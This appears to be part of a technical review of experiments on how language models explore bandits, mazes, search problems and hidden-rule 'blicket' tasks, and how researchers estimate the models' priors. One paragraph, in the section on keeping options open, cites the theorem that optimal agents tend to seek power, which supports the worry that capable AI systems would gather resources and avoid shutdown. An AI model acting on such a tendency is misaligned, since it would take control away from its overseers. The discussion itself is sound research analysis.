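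### Exploration gaps and exploitation gaps

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* avoids the need for an ideal observer by splitting regret into the exploration and exploitation gaps described earlier. Grams, Betz and colleagues have a model play several episodes in the same environment, with a record of everything so far in its prompt, and compute both gaps after each episode. If $R^*$ is the best possible return, $R^{\sigma}$ that of an oracle making the best use of the record, and $R$ the model's own, then

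$$R^* - R = \underbrace{(R^* - R^{\sigma})}_{\text{exploration gap}} + \underbrace{(R^{\sigma} - R)}_{\text{exploitation gap}}$$

In their worked example the best possible return is 15.

| Episode | Model's return | Oracle's return | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Next | 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

In the earlier episode, the model collects every reward it knows about, so all of its regret comes from rewards it hasn't found. In the next episode, it tries a new path, earns only 3, and discovers a transition that makes a return of 12 possible. Its regret doubles, although it has learned something valuable. The exploitation gap of 9 results from exploring, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. Part of the gap was unavoidable, since the model couldn't have used the discovery before making it.

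The split is clean because these environments are deterministic once generated, so one visit is enough to learn a room's contents. With noisy rewards, the best use of a record depends on a prior. After one win from one pull, an oracle with a prior that most arms are poor would estimate the arm's value much lower than an oracle with a uniform prior, so the two would assign the player different gaps.

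In the Treasure Rooms task, a grid of rooms contains balls worth 1 to 10 points, and the player can collect up to three before its steps run out. Grams and colleagues tested eleven models from 2023 and 2024 on four grid sizes, prompting them to gather information about the balls. The table gives each player's average return in the last episode, as a share of the best possible return, and the share of rooms it had explored.

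| Player | Regret | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% |
| o1-mini | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 67% |
| Random walk | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 69% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini had similar regret for nearly opposite reasons. Claude saw little more than half of the rooms and collected rewards well from those, while o1-mini saw most of them and collected rewards poorly. The instruction was to explore, so o1-mini arguably followed it better. Only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro had clearly smaller exploration gaps than the random walk. The other models kept returning to rewarding areas they had found early. All the models had their largest exploration gaps in random mazes, where rewards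 are sparser and an early turn rules out more of the map.

### Bandits from GPT-4 to GPT-5

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for this literature. It tests GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, mostly over 100 rounds. In the harder of its two bandits, one arm gives a reward 60% of the time and the other four do so 40% of the time. The paper compares the models with UCB, Thompson sampling (which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best) and a greedy rule that always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far.

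They counted *suffix failures*, runs in which the player never picks the best arm in the second half of the game. Such a player can't recover by playing longer, because it has stopped collecting evidence about the best arm. GPT-4 with a basic prompt failed this way in half of its runs, compared with 48% for the greedy rule and 2% for UCB.

Reward alone would not have revealed the problem. On a scale where always pulling a bad arm scores 0 and always pulling the best arm scores 1, GPT-4's median reward was 0.63, higher than UCB's 0.55. GPT-4 had only ten runs, and in the lucky ones it found the best arm almost at once and kept pulling it, while UCB was still losing reward to exploration at round 100. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the game to 500 rounds, GPT-4 fell well behind.

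Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when the prompt combined a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a table of each arm's average in place of the raw history. The table contains no new information, so if it makes the difference, GPT-4 had failed because of how it handled the evidence, not because of what it expected of the arms. The evidence that the table matters is suggestive but weak. In a comparison over 200 rounds that changed only the table, suffix failures fell from 12% to 3% of 40 runs, or from about five runs to one.

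*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested the arithmetic on its own by showing models a finished history for five arms and asking only which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got it wrong, especially with long histories or close averages, while GPT-5-mini got every case right. Some of the 2024 failures were therefore arithmetic errors, which recent models no longer make on small bandits.

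The models still had trouble when the best arm depended on a context, such as two numbers on a screen that change which button pays more. Ordinary linear regression beat every model on this task. The comparison favoured regression, because it assumes linear payoffs and the prompt didn't mention that the payoffs were linear. Harris and Slivkins then described the contexts in words and made the payoffs non-linear. Regression now chose correctly only about 70% of the time, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o with a code interpreter still did worse. A poor prior can't easily explain these losses, because regression's own prior was false on this task.

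The same work found that models explore well when the options have meaning. Choosing films and matching titles to paper abstracts both involve far too many options to try, so models proposed a short list of candidates and a standard bandit algorithm chose among them. For films, this did much better than a list built from genres. As in the paint-mixing task, the success comes from the models' prior knowledge, so it is little evidence of how well they explore arms without names.

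Early commitment also persists. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model delegates each of 50 consecutive tasks to one of two other agents, one of which is better. Over 30 runs, UCB mostly ended up with the better agent, while all the language models tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds, often the worse one.

### Searching with a limited budget

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, built three search problems with traps, which are easy early finds that don't lead to better ones. HillSearch has one tall, narrow peak hidden among seven low, wider ones on a line. TreeSearch has some branches that start well and then stall, and others that start poorly but keep improving. In MaxSatSearch, the player sets 15 true-or-false variables and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions are met. Eighty of these are copies of the same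 condition, which requires four particular variables to be set correctly.

The baselines are a few lines of code. The MaxSatSearch baseline spends half its budget on random settings, then changes one variable at a time from the best setting so far. A random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting the repeated condition, so 24 random settings have a 79% chance of meeting it at least once. A player that makes only small changes to its first guess may never meet it, because getting closer to meeting the condition does not raise the score.

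With 48 queries, the models earned the following shares of the maximum score. The figure after each arrow is the best result from four separate runs of 12 queries each.

| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 → 0.91 | 0.64 → 0.91 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.31 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.96 | 0.62 → 0.72 |
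| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 → 0.30 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.39 → 0.57 |
| Simple baseline | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Every model lost to the baseline in a single run, and larger budgets helped the models less than the baselines. This resembles the greedy search on unknown functions. The settings were fairly weak, though, since the GPT-5 models in the table ran with minimal reasoning and the open models had 4 to 8 billion parameters. Medium reasoning didn't reliably help the smaller GPT-5 models. It raised GPT-5-nano's HillSearch score to 0.48 but lowered GPT-5-mini's to 0.58.

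The baselines also had a better prior, in effect, because people who knew about the traps chose their settings. The HillSearch baseline samples widely for 80% of its budget, which makes sense if the function is likely to have a narrow peak but wastes samples if it is a single smooth hill. Losing to this baseline therefore reflects both prior loss and poor optimization.

Splitting the budget into four short runs is more informative. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this can't help a perfect player, since one long run could always make the same queries. Yet GPT-5 gained 31 points on TreeSearch when its memory was wiped three times. Each short run starts with the same weights and instructions, so GPT-5's earlier results must have been hurting its performance. In a long run, models tended to follow whichever branch they had entered all the way down, and a restart gave them another chance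 to pick a good one.

Replacing the history with six successive summaries also raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch. But these summaries listed the unexplored stretches of the line, which comes close to telling the model where to look next.

### Moves that no strategy would make

All of these comparisons depend on a baseline whose prior might happen to suit the task better than the model's. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, instead count only moves that no reasonable strategy would make. Their agent walks on a grid and sees only the cells it has visited and which neighbouring cells it can enter. Some cells hold subtasks with random four-character names, and the agent must complete them in an order it also has to discover. The generator sets the size of the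 map, how sparse the subtasks are and how many depend on one another.

At each step, a program identifies the cells worth heading for. If no known subtask is ready to complete, these are only the unvisited cells. If the final goal is ready, only the goal qualifies. In most other situations, the agent may reasonably either explore or head for a subtask that is ready. A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any worthwhile cell. When there are several such cells, the agent could step back and forth between them forever, getting closer to one with each step. The program therefore also counts signs of going in circles since the last progress, such as closing a loop or entering the same cell for a third time, but it doesn't penalize backing out of a dead end once.

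This measure requires no assumption about what the agent expects to find, since hardly any belief would justify searching an empty corridor a third time. It misses many errors, but those it detects are very probably failures of optimization. It is therefore a useful complement to regret, which captures every error but can't separate the causes.

Park and colleagues ran 13 models with a budget of three steps per open cell. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time. Across the models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 95% of the variation in success, while the logarithm of the exploitation error rate accounted for less than 1%. This is partly due to the design of the task, because an agent can't complete subtasks it hasn't found, however good it is at exploitation.

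Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 both scored perfectly but chose different routes in the second half of an episode. Gemini kept passing through unvisited cells, while Opus tended to return through cells it knew, even when both routes were equally long. Neither habit does any harm there, because new information is worthless once the only remaining task is to reach the goal. Success rates don't measure these preferences, and an experimenter interested in priors would want to know what happens when the two routes differ slightly in length.

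For weaker models, presentation mattered a lot. Adding a written summary of visited cells, reachable cells and completed subtasks raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 93% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 52% to 89%. The agent had already seen everything in the summary, so the models' beliefs about the map can't have been the main problem. On four hand-made maps, Park and colleagues also replaced the random names with steps in cooking pasta. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Flash Lite's stayed at 25%, but its errors shifted from exploitation towards exploration.

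### Training a model to explore

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained small Qwen3 models on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and blackjack. The model played each game three times in a row with its earlier attempts in context. Training rewarded the total number of wins, so the model could benefit from sacrificing the first attempt to gather information. The researchers tested it on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind, which were not in the training set. The table gives success on the third attempt for the 8-billion-parameter model.

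| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
| Same games, one attempt at a time | 45% | 21% |
| Same games, three linked attempts | 55% | 59% |

The 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, a much larger model, on the average of the two tasks. After a failure, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on linked attempts visited 4.7 new states on its second attempt, compared with 1.6 for the original model. Ordinary training on single attempts raised the number nearly as much, to 4.1, so the advantage in Mastermind must come mostly from using information better.

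Ordinary training can also reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents explore text environments without a task and measured the share of important objects and places they found. Task-focused training lowered this share from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B. The two results are compatible, because a model can learn to vary its attempts after failing at a task and still explore little when it has no task.

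Training changes a model's weights, so it can change the model's prior as well as its skill. A model that has played hundreds of games with hidden information may simply have learned to expect that its first attempt will miss something, which is correct in mazes and Mastermind. An environment in which the obvious first move is nearly always right would show whether the model now explores too much.

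### Rising scores without learning from reward

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model whose score rises from one attempt to the next is learning from its rewards. A model attempted the same task repeatedly, with a sample of its earlier attempts and their rewards in the prompt. Other versions flipped the rewards so that the best attempt had the worst score, replaced them with random values, or left them out. The tasks were two sets of programming problems, with up to 50 attempts each, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, with 10 attempts.

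Qwen-3.5-9B improved over a version with no history on all three sets of tasks, and it improved almost as much with flipped, random or missing rewards. Flipping the rewards lowered the curve slightly on the programming problems, so the rewards did have some effect. Kwon and colleagues then held the earlier attempts constant and varied only the rewards, for six small and mid-range models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Of 360 pairs of a model and a problem, 213 showed no benefit from the history, 133 improved but did at least as well with one of the two kinds of false rewards, and only 14 did best with true rewards.

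The figure of 14 probably understates the role of reward somewhat. If the rewards made no difference, true rewards would still beat both false kinds by chance in about a third of the improved cases. They did so in only a tenth, presumably because many cases were ties. Ties count as insensitive, but when a model solves a problem in every version, we can't tell whether the rewards helped.

Seeing ten earlier programs roughly doubled how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced one of them, from 16% to 34%. Changing a program's reward altered how often the model copied it by at most 1.4 percentage points, but moving the best program to the end of the list raised how often the model copied it from 3% to 13%. Labelling every attempt a failure or instructing the model to try something different barely reduced copying. These patterns are habits in the sense used earlier, and they are strong enough to be mistaken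 for learning.

A model can often spot a bug in a program without seeing the program's score, but a random name gives it no evidence of how good a bandit arm is. If the experimenter also shuffles the arms between games, a player that ignores rewards can't beat chance on average, so a rising score in such a bandit does show learning from reward.

Flipping the reported rewards is an even sharper test for bandits. In the three-armed example with payoffs of 75, 50 and 25, a player who tries each arm once and keeps the best has a regret of 0.15. If the experimenter reports 25 for the best arm and 75 for the worst, the same player settles on the worst arm, and its true regret is 0.85. A player that ignores rewards has the same regret in both versions, so the difference between the two regrets measures how much rewards guide the choices. For mazes, where much of the learning is about walls rather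 than rewards, the equivalent control would be to substitute the record of a different maze.

### When keeping options open is optimal

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that optimal players of MDPs tend to move towards states from which they can still reach many others. The theorem is best known in AI safety, where it supports the worry that capable systems would seek resources and avoid shutdown under a wide range of goals. It also means that the same tendency in a model playing random MDPs is not, by itself, evidence of a bias towards caution or flexibility.

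In a small example, a player can go left to ending A, or right to a junction and then choose ending B, C or D. Each ending has a different reward, and the player can see all four. If the generator shuffles the rewards among the endings, a patient optimal player goes right 75% of the time because three of the four endings are there, even if it doesn't value options for their own sake. Turner and colleagues generalise this to MDPs in which the options after one action include a copy of the options after another. Shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states produces at least as many versions that favour the larger set of options as versions that favour the smaller set, provided that the player is patient enough in the cases where timing matters.

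The optimal rate of going right depends on the details of the generator and on what the player can see. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the junction adds one extra move, and the player sees every reward before moving, then going right is best with probability $0.75\gamma$. This is 67.5% with a discount factor of 0.9 and 37.5% with a factor of 0.5. If the player instead sees the rewards at B, C and D only at the junction, and A's only on arrival, then with a factor of 0.9 going right is worth 0.675 on average and going left 0.5, so the optimal player always goes right. With that factor, a model that goes right 85% of the time keeps its options open too often when it sees the rewards in advance and not often enough when it doesn't.

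The models in the strategy study often recommended pursuing both options at once, which is another way of keeping options open. Whether this is a bias depends on how often such companies gain by delaying the choice, which nobody knows. In a generated MDP, value iteration can compute exactly how often delaying helps if the player knows the rewards.

A model can match the optimal rate and still choose badly. With visible rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, a model that went right in a random 67.5% of games would have the correct rate but make the better choice only 56% of the time. The experimenter should count separately how often the model keeps its options open when committing would earn more reward, and how often it commits when waiting would earn more. A model that only plans badly will make both kinds of error, while one with a real leaning will make mostly one kind, even in games where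 either error would lose the same amount of reward.

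## Hidden-rule tasks and direct estimates of a prior

In bandits and MDPs, players gather information to earn reward. In hidden-rule tasks, there is no reward, and players only have to find the correct explanation of what they have seen. The best-known one comes from developmental psychology. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it, and the player has to find out which objects are blickets and what rule the machine follows. Under an OR rule, any single blicket switches the machine on, while an AND rule requires all the blickets to be on it together.

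Adults who only observe the evidence tend to assume an OR rule even when the evidence supports AND, while preschool children infer AND readily. Language models learn largely from text written by adults, so they may have acquired the same tendency. An early test, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), described an AND machine and an OR machine in words and asked models which one a new machine resembled. In half of the conditions, the examples did not settle which, so the right answer was to be unsure. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), the models of that time, GPT-3 and PaLM, could not work out the causal structure from observations alone.

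### Eliminating 32 hypotheses

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let people and models run their own tests on a machine with four objects, two of which were blickets. Four objects form 16 possible sets of blickets, so with two rules there are 32 hypotheses. (With no blickets at all, an OR machine never switches on and an AND machine always does.) If a test cuts the number of hypotheses that fit the evidence from $N_{t-1}$ to $N_t$, the player gains

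$$\log_2\left(\frac{N_{t-1}}{N_t}\right)$$

bits of information. Going from 32 hypotheses to one takes 5 bits.

Suppose A and B are the blickets and the player tries each object alone. The table gives the machine's response, the number of hypotheses left and the bits gained.

| Object tested | OR machine | AND machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | on, 10 left, 1.68 bits | off, 22 left, 0.54 bits |
| B | on, 5 left, 1.00 bits | off, 17 left, 0.37 bits |
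| C | off, 2 left, 1.32 bits | off, 14 left, 0.28 bits |
| D | off, 1 left, 1.00 bits | off, 12 left, 0.22 bits |

The player can solve the OR machine in four tests. On the AND machine, the same four tests leave eleven AND hypotheses, one for every set of two or more objects, and the possibility that nothing works. The player now has good evidence for AND but no idea which objects matter. If it then tries pairs in random order, it needs 3.5 more tests on average, or 7.5 in total.

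Samiei and colleagues ran each model 24 times per rule and recruited 51 adults per rule. An answer counted as fully correct if both the set of objects and the rule were right.

| Player | AND correct | OR correct | Tests in correct AND runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 8.0 |
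| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 12.0 |
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 | 11.2 |

Every player did worse on AND, and for DeepSeek's reasoning model the gap is very large. The model figures are less certain than they look, because there are only six ways to choose two blickets from four objects. Samiei and colleagues ran each of them four times at a temperature of 0, where a model's output varies very little. The effective sample is therefore closer to six than to 24, and GPT-5's two failures could easily both come from one awkward configuration.

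GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that strong models still do worse than the "top human" players on AND, but they chose those six players for having solved the task perfectly, so no model could have beaten them.

### An OR prior or too few tests

It is tempting to conclude from the first table that AND rules simply need more evidence, and Samiei and colleagues do. But that depends on testing objects one at a time. An AND machine is on when no blicket is missing from it, which means that the objects left on the table include no blickets. So if $S$ is the set of blickets, $T$ the set of objects on the machine and $T^c$ the objects left off, then

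$$\text{AND}_S(T) = 1 - \text{OR}_S(T^c)$$

Every strategy for solving OR machines therefore has a mirror image that solves AND machines equally fast. Instead of putting one object on an empty machine, the player takes one object off a full one. If A and B are the blickets, running the tests BCD, ACD, ABD and ABC in order on the AND machine leaves 10, 5, 2 and then 1 hypothesis. The same four tests on the OR machine leave 12.

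An ideal observer that gives all 32 hypotheses equal weight would start by testing a pair of objects instead of using either method. Half of the hypotheses predict that a pair will switch the machine on, so this test yields exactly 1 bit, compared with an average of 0.90 bits for a single object. If the observer always picks the most informative next test and breaks ties at random, then by the mirror argument it needs the same number of tests on average for both rules. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, likewise found that an oracle with equal priors solved AND and OR machines in similar numbers of actions.

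The rules themselves therefore explain none of the gap. AND machines take longer for players who start with single objects, which is a sensible way to start if they expect OR. For a player who picks the most informative next test and considers all sets of blickets equally likely, the best first test is a single object if they give OR a probability above 71%, a pair if it is between 29% and 71%, and three objects if it is below 29%. The first test could thus serve as a rough measure of the player's prior. Samiei and colleagues report that the average adult started with single objects and moved gradually to pairs, while the best players switched quickly to combinations.

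This would fit either a strong prior for OR or the habit of changing one thing at a time. Schools teach that habit as good scientific practice, and it loses only 0.10 bits of information on the first test. Participants didn't learn that there were just two possible rules until they had finished testing. An experimenter could instead announce at the start that both rules are equally likely. A player who believed this and still began with single objects would be following a habit.

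The human errors suggest that an OR prior is only part of the explanation. Of the 17 adults who failed on AND, about half chose the right rule but the wrong objects, so they had abandoned any initial assumption of OR. Those who failed also seem to have stopped early. Adults averaged 9.6 tests on AND machines, and those who succeeded averaged 11.2, which implies about 6.3 for those who failed. The average on OR machines was almost the same, at 6.4. When the models got the objects wrong, they usually misclassified only one, which again looks more like an unfinished search than a firm belief in the wrong rule.

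GX-Chen and colleagues gave models the observations that an oracle had collected, so the models didn't have to search for evidence. Some still did worse on AND. Too few tests can't explain those failures. They could come from a prior for OR or from poor reasoning about combinations, and separating the two would require an explicit statement of the prior.

People learned more from evidence when they collected it themselves. Samiei and colleagues paired each active participant with an observer who watched the same tests and results. On AND machines, 69% of the active participants identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers. Presumably the observers did not know which question each test was meant to answer. A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% identified the right objects.

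### A test with ambiguous evidence

Another approach is to give the model evidence that fits more than one rule and see which rule it favours. GX-Chen and colleagues adapted such a test from studies of children and adults, in which some objects, called blickets, can switch on a machine. Object A does nothing alone, B does nothing alone, and A and C together switch the machine on. The evidence never includes C alone, so the rule could be OR, in which case only C is a blicket, or AND, in which case both A and C may be. The models judged whether A is a blicket after seeing examples of OR machines, AND machines or neither, and their pattern of answers resembled that of adults more than that of children.

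A third possibility in this test is an AND machine whose only blicket is C, which behaves exactly like the corresponding OR machine. An ideal observer that gave equal weight to every combination of blicket set and rule would assign a one-third probability to A being a blicket, so it would answer "no" even without favouring OR. A "no" is therefore weak evidence of a biased prior, and how the answers change after different examples is more informative.

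Children also treat the two rules alike when they explore. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children performed an average of 12.45 actions on AND machines and 12.39 on OR machines. We would expect similar averages if children had equal priors, but children who were simply playing with the machine might produce them too.

The resemblance between models and adults probably doesn't extend to causal reasoning in general. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on problems in which two causes can produce one effect. A reasoner who learns that one cause was present should usually consider the other less likely, but people adjust too little. Most of the models did not share this bias and followed more rule-like strategies than people did.

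### Writing the hypotheses down

GX-Chen and colleagues treated the leaning towards OR as a skewed prior and tried to flatten it without retraining the model. They asked the model for hypotheses, removed duplicates and gave the rest equal weight. The model then had to choose actions that would eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, updating the list after each result. A list of $t$ distinct hypotheses has an entropy of $\log_2 t$ bits, so each added hypothesis increases the initial uncertainty.

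The test used machines with eight objects, which allow 512 hypotheses. As the number of initial hypotheses grew, the models explored better and answered more questions correctly, and the difference between AND and OR machines disappeared. GPT-4o had tested many more combinations on AND machines than on OR machines, and this difference also shrank.

Even when every hypothesis on the list has equal weight, the two rules may not. If the model proposes twelve OR hypotheses and four AND hypotheses, AND still gets only 25% of the weight. The method stops the model from putting most of its weight on one favoured hypothesis, but only if the model also proposes alternatives. The list contains only 16 of the 512 hypotheses, so the true one may well be missing.

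It is also unclear whether the prior was the problem. A written list records what the model has ruled out, which would help a model that reasons badly about combinations as much as one that expects OR. Similarly, Karim and Keon's lists of untried candidates improved search, but information about the landscape did not. A useful control would give the model a list of the same length, with mostly OR hypotheses plus the true AND one. If the model still did better on AND machines, record-keeping would explain most of the improvement.

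### Tests that agree with the current guess

A player can also fail by testing only cases that fit its current guess. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. People who guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10 and 12 were told "yes" and learned little.

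In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) generated many such problems, each with a starting triple that fits four different rules. Over 45 turns, models alternated between guessing the rule and proposing a test. The researchers measured *confirmation bias* as the ratio of tests that contradicted the current guess to tests that agreed with it, so a lower ratio means more bias. Most models had ratios well below 1, and among models of the same type, those with higher ratios found the rule more often.

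They then tried two prompts that psychologists had designed for people. With the first, the player picks a feature of the last example and tests its opposite. With the second, the player has to come up with two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. Among the six models that reasoned at length before answering, these prompts raised the share of rules found from 42% to 56% on average. The five models without such reasoning found 19% of the rules with neither prompt, 25% with the first and 13% with the second.

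When Jhaveri and colleagues turned on reasoning for Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, meaning the model became more biased by this measure. Confirmation bias therefore can't be the main thing limiting these models' performance, even if reducing it helps.

Testing cases that fit the guess is sometimes reasonable, as Klayman and Ha argued in 1987 and Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the guess is wrong. With probability $n$, the true rule is narrower, and half of the triples that fit the guess will fail. Otherwise the true rule is broader, and half of the triples that don't fit the guess will pass. Testing a triple that fits the guess then exposes the error with probability $n/2$, and testing one that doesn't fit exposes it with probability $(1-n)/2$. Triples that fit are therefore better tests whenever $n$ is above one half, so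 a model that mostly proposes them may be acting sensibly on a prior that hidden rules are narrow. That prior would have been wrong in this experiment, where the rules were generally broad. A generator with half narrow and half broad rules would show whether models can adapt.

Jhaveri and colleagues also ran 192 blicket games with four or eight objects. They added XOR as a third rule and again allowed 45 tests. With reasoning on, prompting Qwen3-32B to consider opposites raised its success rate from 57% to 86%. Four objects allow only 16 combinations, so the limit on tests could not have caused failures in the four-object games.

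### When the rule changes

Current models solve the basic task easily. Alderete and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every plain AND and OR machine with no special help, though their prompt named both rules from the beginning. They therefore made a harder version, in which the machine starts as an AND machine and silently switches to another rule with different blickets after it has lit up a certain number of times.

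The study compared the plain model with two scaffolds, which are programs that structure a model's work. The first guides the model through four stages: single objects, combinations, reflection and verification. The second adds a smaller model that checks for signs that the rule has stopped working and, if it finds any, inserts a message that the rule seems to have changed. The table gives results from 110 games per version, with the rule changing after the third activation.

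| Version | Correct | Stopped at the third activation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 87% | 11% |
| Four stages | 77% | 22% |
| Four stages and monitor | 89% | 9% |

Most errors came from games in which the model answered right after its third activation, when the rule had changed but the model had not yet seen any evidence of it. Its answer was reasonable given what it had observed and an ordinary prior that machines keep their rules, so these errors reflect the prior or uncertainty rather than poor inference. When the model had seen at least one result after the change, all three versions were right at least 97% of the time.

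The full scaffold barely beat the plain model, and its advantage was statistically significant only over the four-stage version. The scaffolds helped more when the new rule was an AND of three objects. In one set of these games, counting only those in which the model had seen evidence of the switch, accuracy was 80% for the plain model and 100% for the full scaffold. In a larger set, Alderete and colleagues attribute 94% of the gain to the four stages. The monitor mainly prevented early answers. Because the monitor suggests a hypothesis that the model had not considered, its success shows that the model can use the idea of a changing rule but doesn't show that the model would think of it unaided.

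### Letting each answer generate the next question

In all of these tasks, researchers infer a prior from how a player searches or answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to draw samples from the prior directly, with a method that psychologists had used on people. In one example, the prompt gives a man's current age and asks how long he will live. If the model answers 80, the program picks a random age between 1 and 80 and asks again in a new conversation, with that as the man's current age. After enough rounds, the answers should follow the model's prior for how long men live.

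The argument runs as follows. Call the model's answer a hypothesis $h$ and the information in the prompt data $d$. Assume that the model samples each answer from its posterior, $p(h \mid d)$, and that the program generates new data from $p(d \mid h)$, the same process that the model assumes. If the answers in one round already follow the prior $p(h)$, the distribution of answers in the next round is

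$$\sum_d p(h' \mid d) \sum_h p(d \mid h)\, p(h) = \sum_d p(h' \mid d)\, p(d) = p(h')$$

The inner sum gives the probability of each possible set of data under the prior, and averaging the posterior over those probabilities returns the prior. So once the chain's distribution matches the prior, it stays there. It also converges to the prior from any starting hypothesis, as long as the data are ambiguous enough that any hypothesis can eventually lead to any other. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

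The pessimistic player from the game with one free trial shows how quickly the chain can reach the prior. The player starts with a 0.1 probability that the risky option's chance of winning is 0.8 rather than 0.2. That probability rises to 0.31 after a win and falls to 0.03 after a loss. If the chain starts with a trial generated from 0.8, the player's next answer is 0.8 with probability 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.03, or about 25%. Over the next two rounds, this falls to 13% and then to 10%, which is the prior. If the chain starts from 0.2 instead, the probability is 8% and then 10%.

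Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds on GPT-4, now a very old model. For everyday quantities such as lifespans, film takings and baking times, the most common answers matched those from earlier experiments with people. GPT-4 was more accurate than people about the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate because they apply modern life expectancy. For coins, the chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as they had with people. Zhu and Griffiths made all the comparisons with people by eye, because they had access to the human results only as published graphs.

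As a stronger test, they also checked whether a recovered prior could predict new answers. For judgments about how strongly a protein switches a gene on, predictions from the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which assumes no prior knowledge. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 for the recovered prior and 0.72 for the uniform one, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error. The recovered prior was therefore at best a modest improvement.

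Zhu and Griffiths then used the method on events that GPT-4 usually declined to predict. For superhuman AI, the prompt gave a year for human-level AI and asked when superhuman AI would follow. The program drew the next year for human-level AI at random between 2024 and the model's answer. The median settled at 2042.

This result depends heavily on the assumed process, in which the year of human-level AI is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2024 and the arrival of superhuman AI. There was no reason for GPT-4's predictions to follow that assumption. If GPT-4 had no prior over dates and simply added nine and a half years to whatever year it was shown, the chain would still settle at a median of 2042.

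### Models that don't sample

The other assumption is that the model samples its answers from the posterior. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, argue that models often give practically the same answer every time, even at temperature 1, where sampling should produce variety. In the example with the risky option, a player that always named the likelier hypothesis would answer 0.2 in every round. An experimenter would then estimate its prior for 0.8 as 0% instead of 10%.

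A coin example shows how this can create an apparent prior when the model has none. Suppose the model sees 7 heads in 10 flips and reports that share, 70%. The program flips a simulated coin with that chance of heads ten more times, the model reports the new share, and the process repeats. The expected share stays at 70% throughout. But if all ten flips come up heads, the model reports 100%, and every later flip is heads. Likewise, a chain that reaches 0% stays there. Every chain eventually gets stuck at one of these extremes, and because the expected share is still 70%, it gets stuck at 100% with probability 0.7. Many chains together produce peaks at both ends, much like those that Zhu and Griffiths found, even though the model has no belief that coins are extremely biased.

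Cui and Yu propose checking the method by starting chains from different points. If a chain samples from a posterior, its final distribution shouldn't depend on where it started, so the method has failed if it does. They tested six models on coins. GPT-4o-mini failed, and the share of its chains ending at 100% closely followed the share that started there, as the calculation predicts. Chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around 50% wherever they started, and those from Llama-3.1-70B settled on mostly low values.

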